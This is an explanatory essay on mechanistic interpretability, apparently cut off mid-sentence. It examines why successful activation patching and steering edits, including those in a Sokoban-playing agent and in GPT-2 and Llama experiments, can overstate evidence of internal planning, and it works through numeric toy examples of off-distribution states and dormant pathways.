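# Why successful activation edits can overstate evidence of internal planning

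## What an activation edit is, and what a claim of planning asserts

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) added vectors to the internal state of a neural network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto target squares. The agent then followed a longer route instead of its default short one.

One explanation of this result is that the network holds a plan, the vectors changed it, and the agent followed the new version. The vectors could also have worked without any plan, by forcing the network into a state it never otherwise enters or by altering a simple signal that means "turn here".

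Activation-editing experiments are part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains a network's behaviour through its internal computation. Behaviour alone rarely shows whether a network plans, because a large enough set of learned rules can produce the same moves. Researchers therefore change the network's internal state and check whether its behaviour changes as it would if the network were planning. How strongly a positive result supports a claim of planning depends on the kind of edit and on what "planning" means.

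### Activations and the ways to edit them

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. An activation is the vector of numbers it computes at one layer and position while processing an input. In a language model, a position is a token, which is a word or part of one. In the Sokoban agent, a position is a square of the board, and each of the agent's three layers holds 32 numbers for each of the 64 squares.

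Most language models are transformers, in which every layer adds its output to a running sum. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe this sum, the residual stream, as a shared channel that all components read from and write to. Leaving out some rescaling, layer $\ell$ computes

$$m_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = m_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(m_\ell),$$

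where the attention module (Attn) mainly moves information between positions and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms each position separately. Since the contributions add up, a researcher can change one term and let the network recompute everything downstream of it.

An activation edit is any deliberate change to a model's activations during a run. Let $h$ be the activation on the input under study, $h_{\text{src}}$ the activation at the same place on another input, and $\tilde h$ the edited result. For example, let $h = (3, 1)$ and $h_{\text{src}} = (1, 5)$, and suppose a researcher suspects that the second coordinate carries the plan, so the direction of interest is $v = (0, 1)$.

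Whole-state patching replaces the complete activation:

$$\tilde h = h_{\text{src}} = (1, 5).$$

In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), a language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A third run processes the Colosseum prompt, but with the activation at one layer and position copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output moves towards "Paris", that activation was enough to shift the answer in this context. The choice of prompts determines what the test can locate. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out that a patch from the same sentence in Italian would locate information about the prompt's language, while a patch from a sentence about the Louvre would locate information about the landmark. They also warn that the result holds only for the kinds of prompt tested.

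The direction of the patch also matters. Copying an activation from a run that shows the behaviour into one that lacks it tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying in the other direction tests whether the activation is necessary for it. The two tests can give different results. For example, if a component C responds only when A and B both have the right value, restoring A alone does nothing, even though C cannot work without A.

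Subspace patching swaps only the part of the activation that lies along chosen directions. With $P$ as the projection onto those directions,

$$\tilde h = h + P(h_{\text{src}} - h) = (3, 5).$$

The researcher may pick the directions by hand, take them from a probe, or train them so that the patch produces a desired output, as distributed alignment search (DAS) does.

Steering adds a vector and needs no second input at the time of the edit:

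$$\tilde h = h + \alpha v,$$

which gives $(3, 3)$ for $\alpha = 2$. The vector often comes from a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from activations. A linear probe scores class $k$ by the product $w_k \cdot h$, and Bush and colleagues used the learned $w_k$ itself as the steering vector. Adding $\alpha w_k$ raises the probe's own score for that class by exactly $\alpha \lVert w_k \rVert^2$. A stronger probe reading after the edit is therefore a matter of algebra. A change in the agent's route is not, and that is the part of the result with empirical content.

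Ablation removes a component's contribution $c$ and puts a neutral value in its place:

$$\tilde h = h - c + c_{\text{ref}}.$$

The replacement $c_{\text{ref}}$ can be zero, an average over many inputs, or the value from another input. With $c = (0, 1)$ and $c_{\text{ref}} = 0$, the example becomes $(3, 0)$. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average slightly more principled than zero, because zero has no special meaning in the network.

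In each case the researcher compares a measure $M$ of behaviour with and without the edit:

$$\Delta = M(\text{edited run}) - M(\text{unedited run}).$$

$M$ might be the gap between the model's scores for "Paris" and "Rome", or the share of Sokoban levels in which the agent takes the longer route. An edit "works" when $\Delta$ has the predicted sign and clearly exceeds the effect of a comparison edit, such as a random vector of the same length.

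### What counts as planning

Bush and colleagues define a plan as a sequence of possible future actions. They say a system plans if it forms such plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is guided by them when it acts. This is close to the older usage in classical AI, which treats planning as a search for a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to a goal. Work on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and reward, usually adds that the agent must consult an explicit model of its environment, as the game-playing system MuZero does. The Sokoban agent has no such built-in model, so Bush and colleagues require only that it predict consequences by some means.

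Evaluation is the hardest condition to meet. A program with one stored route for every board would hold a sequence of future actions and act on it, but it would not plan in this sense, because it never computes where a route leads or whether another would be better.

One type of level that Bush and colleagues built helps to distinguish planning from three related concepts. In it, a box stands next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and a second box and target are at the far end. If the agent immediately pushes the near box onto its target, the box blocks the corridor and the agent can no longer solve the level.

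A heuristic maps features of the present situation to an action without evaluating what follows. One example is "push a box whenever a target lies next to it", which fails here. Look-ahead means that information about future moves helps to choose the present one, whether or not the system compares alternatives. For example, an agent is looking ahead if its internal state already marks the corridor as part of its future path and it keeps the entrance clear for that reason. Search means generating and comparing several continuations, such as "near box first" and "far box first". A system plans when it predicts the consequences of such continuations and acts on the comparison.

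Behaviour does not cleanly distinguish these. The rule "never push a box into the mouth of a corridor" is also a heuristic, and an agent following it makes the correct first move without considering the second box. Bush and colleagues ask whether their agent's apparent planning could come from "complex learned heuristics". They also note that earlier work on a chess-playing network found evidence of look-ahead but did not investigate a wider capacity to plan.

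### Five claims between the edit and the conclusion

The inference from "the edit worked" to "the network plans" relies on five claims, any one of which can be false while the others are true.

1. *The edited state is one the network could be in.* In the small example, subspace patching produced $(3, 5)$, a combination that neither input had produced. Perhaps some third input would, perhaps none. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, observe that causal experiments on networks assume realistic edited states and often leave the assumption untested, even where researchers multiply the value of a feature by as much as 15.

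2. *The effect runs through a pathway the network normally uses.* A changed output proves that some route leads from the edited activation to the output. It does not prove that ordinary inputs send anything along that route. Grant and colleagues construct examples in which an edit switches on a hidden pathway and still yields the behaviour that the researcher's hypothesis predicted.

3. *The size of the effect reflects the network and not the editing method.* The researcher sets $\alpha$ in steering, and in DAS an optimiser tunes the direction until the output changes. A large $\Delta$ can record how hard someone pushed, or how well the optimiser did its job.

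4. *The edited variable has future-directed content.* A vector that makes the agent turn left three squares from now differs from one that makes it turn left immediately, and a researcher who looks only at the final route may confuse them.

5. *Evaluating alternatives produced that content.* A network could hold a true representation of its coming route because a rule wrote it there.

An edit that changes a model's next words may not show that the activation has future-directed content, which a claim of planning requires. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reports an exploratory test on written chains of reasoning in which a language model mentions several candidate answers before it settles on one. The experimenters took the activation that preceded a mention of one candidate and replaced it with the activation that preceded a mention of another. This greatly changed what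 the model mentioned next, but its eventual answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, against 0.3% without the edit. A single exploratory run is not enough to explain why the edit had so little effect on the final answer. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) makes a related distinction for stories and verse, between real anticipation of a later event and information about that event that simply helps with the current prediction. A stronger case for planning needs an edit that changes both the later target and the text that prepares for it.

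A successful edit does not by itself test any of the five claims, because success is a difference between two values of $M$. That difference does not show which states natural inputs produce, which of several routes carried the effect, or what a gentler edit would have done. Whole-state patching comes closest to ensuring a realistic state, since the inserted activation occurred on a real input, but that follows from the experiment's design, not from its result. Even then, the rest of the network holds values from the other input.

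The origin of the content is the hardest part of the claim to test with an edit. An edit overwrites the result of whatever the network computed beforehand, so later computation receives the same vector whether a search or a rule produced the original. The Sokoban agent complicates this a little because it passes its state through the same layers repeatedly. An edit therefore also enters later rounds of computation, and how those rounds respond could be informative, though the fact that the edit reaches them is not. Bush and colleagues therefore do not rely on the edits alone, and present separate evidence that plans form and improve inside the agent.

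The claims also fail in different ways. An edit is poor evidence of planning if the edited state is unrealistic, the pathway is dormant or the effect is inflated, but the network may still plan. If the variable concerns only the next move, or a rule set its value, it is wrong to call it the product of planning.

### Why an edit still beats a probe alone

Despite these gaps, an edit can test whether a network uses information, which a probe cannot do. Information is decodable if a probe can read it from an activation, and used if the network's later computation depends on it. Barez and colleagues stress that a probe with high accuracy shows only that information is decodable, because the information may be left over from earlier processing and not used by any later layer. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that probes could recover a property well above chance even when the property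 was random noise for the task the network had learned.

Huang and Chang (2025) show the gap between what a probe can decode and what a network uses most clearly in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*. They trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count squares and rectangles in simple images, up to ten per image, until it made no errors. In the final layers, a linear probe could read the total count from the activation at any one object with over 90% accuracy. Replacing those activations with ones from an image with a different count didn't change the network's answer, because the count had already reached the separate position from which the network takes its answer. A researcher with only the probe would have concluded that the activations at the objects were part of the counting mechanism.

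An edit can catch this error. If later layers do not use a value, overwriting it with another ordinary value changes nothing, so a change in the output is evidence that they do use it. An edit can also expose a probe that found the wrong direction. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) reports that probes fitted by ordinary least squares decoded their target well but gave directions that failed under intervention. The Sokoban edits could have failed in the same way, so their success is some evidence that later layers use the edited values.

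Failed edits also need careful interpretation. In the work on chains of reasoning, steering along a direction taken from the probe did not change the answer on any of 400 items, at the position where the experimenters had expected it to act. They treated this as a fault in the instrument and drew no conclusion about the model.

The edit does not make the probe redundant either. In the middle layers of the counting network, Huang and Chang found activations that a probe could barely decode but that strongly affected the answer. These activations pushed the count towards that of the image they came from without reliably containing that count. Patching one object's activation from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2, even though there was already an object in that position, which suggested that the activation held the total. But when they deleted all but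 the rectangle from a four-object image and patched in the activations of the rectangle and two of the squares, the answer never returned to 4.

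## Edits that create internal states the network never reaches

An edited activation can be a state that no input produces, even if every number in it comes from a real run. Grant and colleagues prove this for a simple case. Suppose that the activations a network produces for one class of inputs fill a disc of radius $r$ around a centre $c$. Take two of them, $c + u$ and $c + v$, and build a patched activation from the first coordinate of one and the second coordinate of the other:

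$$\tilde h = c + (u_1, v_2), \qquad \lVert \tilde h - c \rVert^2 = u_1^2 + v_2^2.$$

Neither $u$ nor $v$ is longer than $r$, but the mixture can be. If $u = (r, 0)$ and $v = (0, r)$, the patched point is $(r, r)$, which is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, about 41% farther out than the edge of the disc.

Most mixtures do not go that far. If natural activations fill the disc evenly and the experimenter picks pairs at random, about 9.5% of mixtures fall outside it. The problem is much worse if natural activations lie only on the rim, because almost no mixture then lands on the rim and half land outside the disc.

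As with the disc, this kind of patching can move activations outside any convex region (one without dents or holes) unless the region is a box with sides parallel to the coordinate axes. In such a box, each coordinate can take any value in its range regardless of the others. In every other convex region, the coordinates constrain one another, and enough patches will eventually break a constraint. DAS rotates the activation into learned coordinates before it swaps some of them, so the natural region would have to be a box in those coordinates to prevent this.

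### How far three common methods stray

To see whether this happens in real networks, Grant and colleagues tested three methods on language models. The first, mean-difference patching, adds the difference between the average activations of two conditions. They used it to swap which entity Llama-3-8B-Instruct associates with which attribute, in 100 contexts and at four token positions in each layer. They then compared the edited activations with natural ones from contexts where the associations really were swapped.

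The second method was the sparse autoencoder, a small network that encodes an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set, then reconstructs the activation from them. They compared 2,000 reconstructions from layer 25 of the same model with natural activations. For DAS, they compared 1,000 patched activations from an existing experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model with natural activations that had the variable values the patch was meant to install.

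Their main measure was the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that one set of points must travel to turn into the other. For two sets of $N$ points it is

$$\mathrm{EMD} = \min_{\sigma} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert h_i - \tilde h_{\sigma(i)} \rVert,$$

where $\sigma$ ranges over all ways of pairing the points one to one. If the natural points are at 0 and 1 and the edited points at 0 and 3, the best pairing moves one point by 0 and the other by 2, and the distance is 1. Two samples of natural activations also differ somewhat, so the distance between natural sets served as the baseline.

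All three methods exceeded the baseline, including the sparse autoencoder, whose reconstruction is supposed to equal the original activation. Grant and colleagues add that this does not make the methods invalid or their published conclusions wrong. The earth mover's distance counts shifts in every direction equally, including directions that later layers ignore, so it doesn't measure whether a shift matters.

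### The right answer through the wrong unit

A small network shows how it can matter. It receives an activation with four coordinates and computes three hidden units. Each unit applies a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero:

$$z_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5),$$
$$z_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5),$$
$$z_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4).$$

The score is $s = z_1 + z_2 + z_3$. A positive score means class A, and a score of zero means class B. Each class has two natural states. The average class-A state is $[0.5, 0.5, 1, 0]$ and the average class-B state is $[0, 0, 1, 0.5]$, so the mean-difference vector from B to A is

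$$\delta = [0.5,\ 0.5,\ 0,\ -0.5].$$

| State | Activation | $z_1$ | $z_2$ | $z_3$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1 | [1, 0, 1, 0] | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, case 2 | [0, 1, 1, 0] | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, case 1 | [0, 0, 1, 0] | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 2 | [0, 0, 1, 1] | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 1, plus $\delta$ | [0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5] | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, case 2, plus $\delta$ | [0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5] | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
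| Either edited state, projected | [0.5, 0.5, 1, 0] | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The edit makes the network classify both class-B cases as class A, and their edited scores match those of the two natural class-A cases. A researcher who looked only at the output would conclude that $\delta$ carries whatever the network uses to recognise class A.

In case 1, however, the whole score comes from the third unit, which no natural input of either class activates. That unit responds only when $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds $h_3 + h_4$. The two sums are equal in natural class-A states, and the edit makes the first sum larger than the second by pushing the fourth coordinate to −0.5, a value that never occurs naturally.

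Case 2 ends up in class A because the edit failed to remove all of class B. It does use the first unit, as natural class-A inputs sometimes do, but the first two coordinates contribute only 0.375 + 0.125, which the bias of −0.5 cancels exactly. The remaining 0.25 comes from the fourth coordinate, a remnant of class B that is zero in every natural class-A state.

Grant and colleagues test the edit by moving each edited state to the nearest point in the convex hull of the natural class-A states. The hull contains all weighted averages of those states, here the line segment between $[1, 0, 1, 0]$ and $[0, 1, 1, 0]$. Both edited states project to the segment's midpoint, where all three units are zero and the network no longer outputs A. Grant and colleagues conclude that the edit worked only because it left the natural region.

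The arithmetic supports that conclusion for this vector, but the projection test is less decisive than it looks. At a point $[a, 1-a, 1, 0]$ on the segment, the first unit is active when $a$ is above 0.5 and the second when $a$ is below 0.5, so the midpoint is the only point that the network does not assign to class A. The midpoint is also only an average of two natural states, not a natural state itself. Had the projection landed slightly to either side, the network would have output A through a normal unit. A researcher who uses projection should therefore also check whether the projected state is natural.

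### When the departure matters

Some departures from the natural region have no effect on later computation. For a function $\psi$, such as all the layers after the edit, Grant and colleagues define the behavioural null-space over a set of states $X$ as

$$\mathcal{N}(\psi, X) = \{v : \psi(x + v) = \psi(x) \text{ for all } x \in X\}.$$

They call this kind of departure harmless to claims about $\psi$ as a whole. A departure is pernicious if it undermines the claim, for example by activating a dormant pathway (their term is "hidden pathway"), as the third unit did above. Makelov, Lange and Nanda had earlier described an illusion in subspace patching that also depends on a dormant direction.

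Whether an edit can safely create a state the network never reaches depends on what the researcher wants to claim. Suppose a layer computes $h_1 + h_2$, and an edit changes $(2, 1)$ to $(3, 0)$. The output is still 3, so a claim about the layer's output is unaffected, but a claim about how much the first coordinate contributes would be wrong because the edit raised that contribution from 2 to 3.

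An edit can also create a state the network never reaches without making the results misleading. Suppose later layers use only the sign of $b$, and $b$ normally rises with another coordinate $a$, so that natural states include $(a, b) = (1, 0.2)$ and $(5, 3)$. Patching $b$ from the first state into the second gives $(5, 0.2)$, which never occurs naturally. The output does not change, because 0.2 and 3 have the same sign, and the experiment still correctly shows how later layers use $b$.

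Adding $\delta$ makes the ReLU network answer A, but this does not show that the network normally recognises class A through $\delta$. Similarly, an edit to a Sokoban agent could be good evidence that a vector can redirect the agent but poor evidence that the agent's own route depends on a plan stored along that vector.

Grant and colleagues propose a practical check for cases where the null-space captures all the harmless departures. The researcher estimates the natural region from the nearest natural states, projects the edited state onto it, and keeps the leftover vector. The researcher then adds that vector to many natural states to see whether it changes the output on its own. For the first edited state above, the leftover is $[0, 0, 0, -0.5]$. Adding it to the natural state $[1, 0, 1, 0]$ raises the score from 0.25 to 0.5 and switches on the third unit, so it counts as harmful. Grant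 and colleagues say the check is only approximate and they have no principled way to classify departures for every possible claim.

The check can also miss dormant behavioural changes, which have no visible effect in the contexts a researcher tests and alter the output in others. To build one, Grant and colleagues give the same network a third class, C, and a number $v_4$ that comes from the context:

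$$y_A = z_1 + z_2 + 0.5z_3, \qquad y_B = 0.25, \qquad y_C = z_3 + v_4 - 1.$$

The network picks the class with the highest value, and A wins ties with B. In the first edited state, the values for A, B and C are 0.25, 0.25 and $v_4 - 0.5$. In the natural state $[1, 0, 1, 0]$, they are 0.25, 0.25 and $v_4 - 1$. When $v_4 = 0.5$, both states give A, so the edit appears to succeed. When $v_4 = 1$, the natural state still gives A, but the edited state gives C.

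The researcher could not have predicted this from the first context. Researchers cannot test every context, so Grant and colleagues recommend that they report how far their edits fall outside the null-space and repeat the edits in varied contexts.

### Strength, plateaus and random vectors

Researchers usually choose the steering strength $\alpha$ by checking whether the behaviour changes. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) searched over multipliers from 0.5 to 64 for function vectors, which add up the average outputs of the attention heads that matter most for a task. This kind of search selects multipliers that change the behaviour, with no penalty for pushing activations outside their natural region. Function vectors can be short compared with the activations they modify, so a multiplier of 64 doesn't by itself show that an edit has left that region. It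 is better to compare the displacement with the change that natural inputs cause at the same place in the network.

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, made this comparison for function vectors in a Qwen and a Llama model. They gave each model ten worked examples of a task, such as translation from English to Spanish, followed by a query. In a second version of each prompt, they shuffled the answers among the examples so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. They then edited the activation at the last token of the shuffled prompt and measured how much the model's preference for the correct answer rose.

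The reference edit copied in the last-token activations from the correct prompt at the chosen layer and every later layer. The table gives each edit's effect as a share of the reference edit's effect, averaged over 64 new prompts per model.

| Edit at the last token of the shuffled prompt | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Activation from the correct prompt, one layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector at the chosen strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
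| Function vector shortened to the size of the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Random vector, as long as the function vector | 0.175 | −0.316 to 0.085 |
| Three other meaningful directions, equally long | 0.612 to 0.665 | −0.316 to 0.085 |

The function vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. At natural size, they had almost no effect.

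The Qwen results also isolate the effect of length. One of the three meaningful directions was the difference between the correct and shuffled activations. Copying the correct activation into one layer adds exactly this difference at its natural length, and achieved 0.014. Scaling the same direction to the length of the function vector achieved at least 0.612.

Shih and colleagues selected one task and layer per model because steering worked well there, so the results are weak evidence about steering in general. The weak effect of the natural activation also does not prove that the layer is unimportant, since the model may spread the relevant information over several positions or build it later. The results do rule out the possibility that steering worked at these two sites by recreating the natural activation.

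Small edits can fail where large ones succeed partly because natural activations tend to sit on plateaus, regions where small changes barely affect the output. In the interim report *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Stefan Heimersheim rotated real activations in an early layer of GPT-2 small towards random directions. The model's output probabilities hardly changed until the angle reached about 40°. When he started from artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones, the output began to change immediately. He cautions that this may mostly show that GPT-2 behaves oddly off distribution.

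*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) found similar regions with sharp boundaries, which became clearer with more training and in larger models. *Activation plateaus* (2025) traces them to the MLPs of GPT-2 Large. The experiment moved gradually from one prompt's activation to another's. Freezing the MLP outputs during this move removed the plateaus, while freezing the attention modules had little effect. Some pairs of prompts produced no plateau even when nothing was frozen.

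Plateaus make both outcomes of a steering experiment harder to interpret. A small edit may fail even though the network uses the direction, because the edit stays on the plateau, while a large edit may succeed by crossing a boundary that natural variation along that direction would never reach. Researchers can't distinguish these cases by measuring the effect at a single strength. Plotting the effect against edit strength, with the natural range marked, makes it much easier to tell which case applies.

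*Why Steering Works* (2026) models steering on the assumption that a network's general capability falls as stronger steering pushes its activations away from the region they naturally occupy. Because the model assumes this relation, its success in describing steering is not independent proof that distance from natural states causes the loss of capability.

Plateaus also explain why a random vector of equal length is a weak control. In a space with $d$ dimensions, the component of a random vector of length $L$ within any given set of $k$ orthogonal directions has an average squared length of only $L^2k/d$. Suppose the relevant behaviour depends on 10 orthogonal directions out of 4,096. A steering vector of length 10 that lies entirely within them moves the activation by 10 along those directions, while a random vector of length 10 moves it by about 0.5. The control is therefore about 20 times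 weaker along the directions that matter, and the activation may well stay on the plateau.

Experimental results are consistent with this explanation. *Finding features in transformers* (2026) compares random directions in three model families with differences between average activations, such as the difference between English and Mandarin text. Edits along random directions had to be much larger to produce a strong response. *Evidence for feature specific error correction in LLMs* reports that, in six models, such difference vectors also had stronger effects than mixtures of them. Almost any direction that carries a real feature could therefore have a stronger effect than a random one, even if the feature is unrelated to the researcher's hypothesis.

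In Qwen, the correct function vector scored 0.544 and the random direction scored 0.175, but a function vector of the same length for a different task scored at least 0.612. In Llama, only the correct function vector had a large effect. A researcher who had used only the random control would have wrongly concluded that the vector's effect in Qwen was specific to its task.

Random directions are more realistic if they have the mean and covariance of real activations, and Heimersheim found that these affect the output much more than uniformly random ones. A vector from the current activation to another also subtracts the current activation. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating sensitive directions in GPT-2*, found that directions with this subtraction change the output more on average. Heimersheim then became less confident in his earlier finding that directions towards real activations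 leave the plateau sooner than random ones.

A more informative control tests how later computation uses the edited value. Shih and colleagues fine-tuned a model to track a hidden state through a series of moves and write down each intermediate state. They then changed the internal value of one written state, within a 16-dimensional subspace, without changing the visible text. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the edited state in 80% and 91% of cases, compared with about 2% when they edited random subspaces of the same size. The answer also changed when the next move changed, so the edit had supplied a state that the model used to compute its answer, not just the answer itself.

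In the first version of the task, a function vector produced the intended next state nearly as often, in 64% of cases. But it moved the activation 2.19 times as far, and at most 13.4% of its squared length lay in the subspace that held the state.

### Keeping edits close to natural states

The counterfactual latent loss, which Grant and colleagues adapt from earlier work, adds a penalty to the training of DAS. For each patch, it takes natural activations that already have the variable values the patch should produce, averages them into a target $h_{\text{CL}}$, and penalises the distance from it:

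$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \tilde h - h_{\text{CL}} \rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\tilde h, h_{\text{CL}}), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \epsilon\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{DAS}}.$$

In the 7-billion-parameter model, small values of $\epsilon$ reduced the earth mover's distance without making the patches less accurate. Another experiment, on a small network with ten classes and artificial activations, used a version of the loss that applies only to the directions DAS identifies as causal. Training on the behaviour alone gave a distance of 0.032 along the relevant features and an accuracy of 0.997, while training on the new loss alone gave a distance of 0.007 and an accuracy of 0.9988. The two edits were almost equally accurate, but the first strayed more than four times as far from the states the network normally reaches.

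Those accuracies already covered classes that were not used to train the directions. In a harder test, Grant and colleagues learned the directions on a closely spaced group of classes and tested them on a more widely spaced group, or the reverse. The new loss did better than the behavioural one in this test. Across 30 training runs, a larger distance in training was associated with lower accuracy on the new classes and explained 73% of the variance in that accuracy. The evidence comes from an artificial task.

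Grant and colleagues warn that a smaller distance "does not guarantee elimination of hidden pathways". An edit can also aim at the wrong target. In their ReLU network, if the researcher labels states only as A or B, the target for an edit towards class A is the class-A average, $[0.5, 0.5, 1, 0]$. The network does not classify this average as A, so even an edit that reached it exactly would fail. Averaging gives a suitable target only if the labels separate the two kinds of class-A state, so the researcher must already know which differences matter. To study planning this way, the researcher must know which natural activations contain the same plan, which is usually what the experiment is supposed to find out.

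Manifold steering goes further by fitting the shape of the natural region. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the activations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. For weekdays, the curve is a loop. They then moved the activation from one day to another, either along the loop or in a straight line.

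The straight line from Monday to Thursday passes near the middle of the points for the seven days. If those points were evenly spaced on a circle, the line would come within a quarter of the radius of the centre. The whole line lies inside the convex hull of the seven points, so projecting onto the hull would not have corrected it.

The model's answer moved through the days in order along the loop. Along the straight line, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours, and near the middle, unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single day. Wurgaft and colleagues added up how far the outputs strayed from the model's natural ones along each path, and the total was 0.34 for the loop and 0.93 for the straight line. The curved path also did better for months, letters and ages, and the average improvement was 2.8-fold.

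They found the same pattern in a network that predicts video frames of a car climbing a hill. Steering along a straight path gave blurred or ambiguous car positions, while steering along the curved path moved the car smoothly. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) likewise reports that steering along a fitted curve keeps a language model's predictions closer to the intended distribution than steering along a straight line.

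However, natural outputs do not guarantee natural activations. Wurgaft and colleagues also searched for activations that would make the outputs follow a natural path, without requiring the activations to be natural. For weekdays, the path they found matched the fitted loop with an $R^2$ of 0.77, against 0.42 for a straight line. For ages, the $R^2$ was only 0.47. They also confined the search to 32 dimensions of the space in which they had fitted the curve, so it could not have found paths elsewhere.

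Fitting the curve required knowing in advance that days form a cycle and ages a sequence. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) tries to remove this requirement by learning the shape from unlabeled data. A plan would still be harder to edit than a weekday. In these tasks the edited concept was also the model's answer, so it was easy to check whether the output looked natural. A plan is an intermediate quantity that affects many later actions, and Wurgaft and colleagues note that their experiments did not attempt to control intermediate quantities.

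## Edits that act through pathways the network does not normally use

An edit can also produce the predicted behaviour through a pathway that is inactive on ordinary inputs, such as the third unit in Grant and colleagues' ReLU network. Subspace patching is especially prone to this because a patch can turn a difference that later layers ignore into one that changes the output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) explained how this happens in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* and found examples in two language models.

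### How a patch switches on a dormant direction

For a single direction $v$ of length 1, a subspace patch swaps the coefficient $v \cdot h$ for that of the other input. With $\Delta = h_{\text{src}} - h$,

$$\tilde h = h + (v \cdot h_{\text{src}} - v \cdot h)\,v = h + (v \cdot \Delta)\,v.$$

The patch can only work if the two inputs differ along $v$ and moving the activation along $v$ can change the output. A direction the network uses to carry information has both properties, but a direction can also get them from two unrelated sources.

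Makelov and colleagues call a direction disconnected if changing the activation along it never affects the output. They call a direction dormant if it could affect the output but has nearly the same value on all natural inputs. Suppose later layers receive the activation only through a matrix $W$, as they do with the hidden activations of an MLP. Any direction then splits into two perpendicular parts, $v = n + r$, where $n$ is disconnected ($Wn = 0$) and $r$ is connected to the output. The patch changes what later layers receive by

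$$W\tilde h - Wh = (n \cdot \Delta + r \cdot \Delta)\,Wr.$$

The term $n \cdot \Delta$ measures how much the inputs differ along $n$, a difference that $W$ normally discards. In the patch, this difference helps determine how far the activation moves along $r$. If $r$ is dormant, $r \cdot \Delta$ is close to zero, so nearly all of the effect comes from the discarded difference. Patching along either direction alone would have little or no effect, because $Wn = 0$ and the inputs barely differ along $r$.

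### A network with three neurons

Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that copies its input $x$ to its output. It multiplies $x$ by the weights $(1, 0, 1)$ to get three hidden neurons, then combines them with the weights $(0, 2, 1)$:

$$x \;\mapsto\; h = (x, 0, x) \;\mapsto\; 0 \cdot x + 2 \cdot 0 + 1 \cdot x = x.$$

Neuron 3 carries the signal. Neuron 1 also holds $x$, but its output weight is zero, so it is disconnected. Neuron 2 has the largest output weight but is always zero, so it is dormant. The table shows the results of patching activations from a run on input 5 into a run on input 1.

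| What the patch replaces | Hidden activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neuron 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Neuron 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neuron 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neurons 1 and 2 together | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt2$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, the coefficient along the direction is $1/\sqrt2$ on input 1 and $5/\sqrt2$ on input 5. Multiplying the difference, $4/\sqrt2$, by the direction gives $(2, 2, 0)$. Neuron 1 differs by 4 between the two inputs, and the patch adds half of that difference to neuron 2, which no natural input activates. Neuron 2 has an output weight of 2, so this adds 4 to the output, exactly the gap between the two outputs. Neuron 3 stays at its old value of 1.

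A researcher who looked only at the output could not tell this patch from the one on neuron 3. Patching neurons 1 and 2 together has no effect, even though the misleading direction involves only those two neurons, because each neuron then takes the value it normally has on the other input.

The even mix of the two neurons is also the most effective. If the direction makes an angle $\alpha$ with neuron 1, the patch transfers a share $\sin\alpha\cos\alpha$ of the difference to neuron 2, which peaks at one half when $\alpha$ is 45°. A direction trained with DAS should therefore tend towards a roughly equal mix of the two neurons.

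### A misleading direction in GPT-2

The first real example comes from GPT-2 Small, which should complete sentences such as "Anna and Paul went to the park, and Paul gave a ball to" with "Anna". Wang and colleagues had already traced how it does this. Four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal that encodes whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in layers 9 to 11 use the signal to attend to the other name and copy it. The MLP in layer 8 sits between the two groups, but Wang and colleagues found that it contributed little.

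Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for the name-order signal at the last token. They trained one direction in the hidden activations of the layer-8 MLP and another in the residual stream just after that layer. Their test sentences used names, objects, places and a template that did not occur in training. Each patch came from the same sentence with the two names in the opposite order, so a successful patch would make the model prefer the repeated name.

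They measured success with the logit difference $D$, the model's raw score for the correct name minus its score for the repeated one, and reported the average fractional decrease

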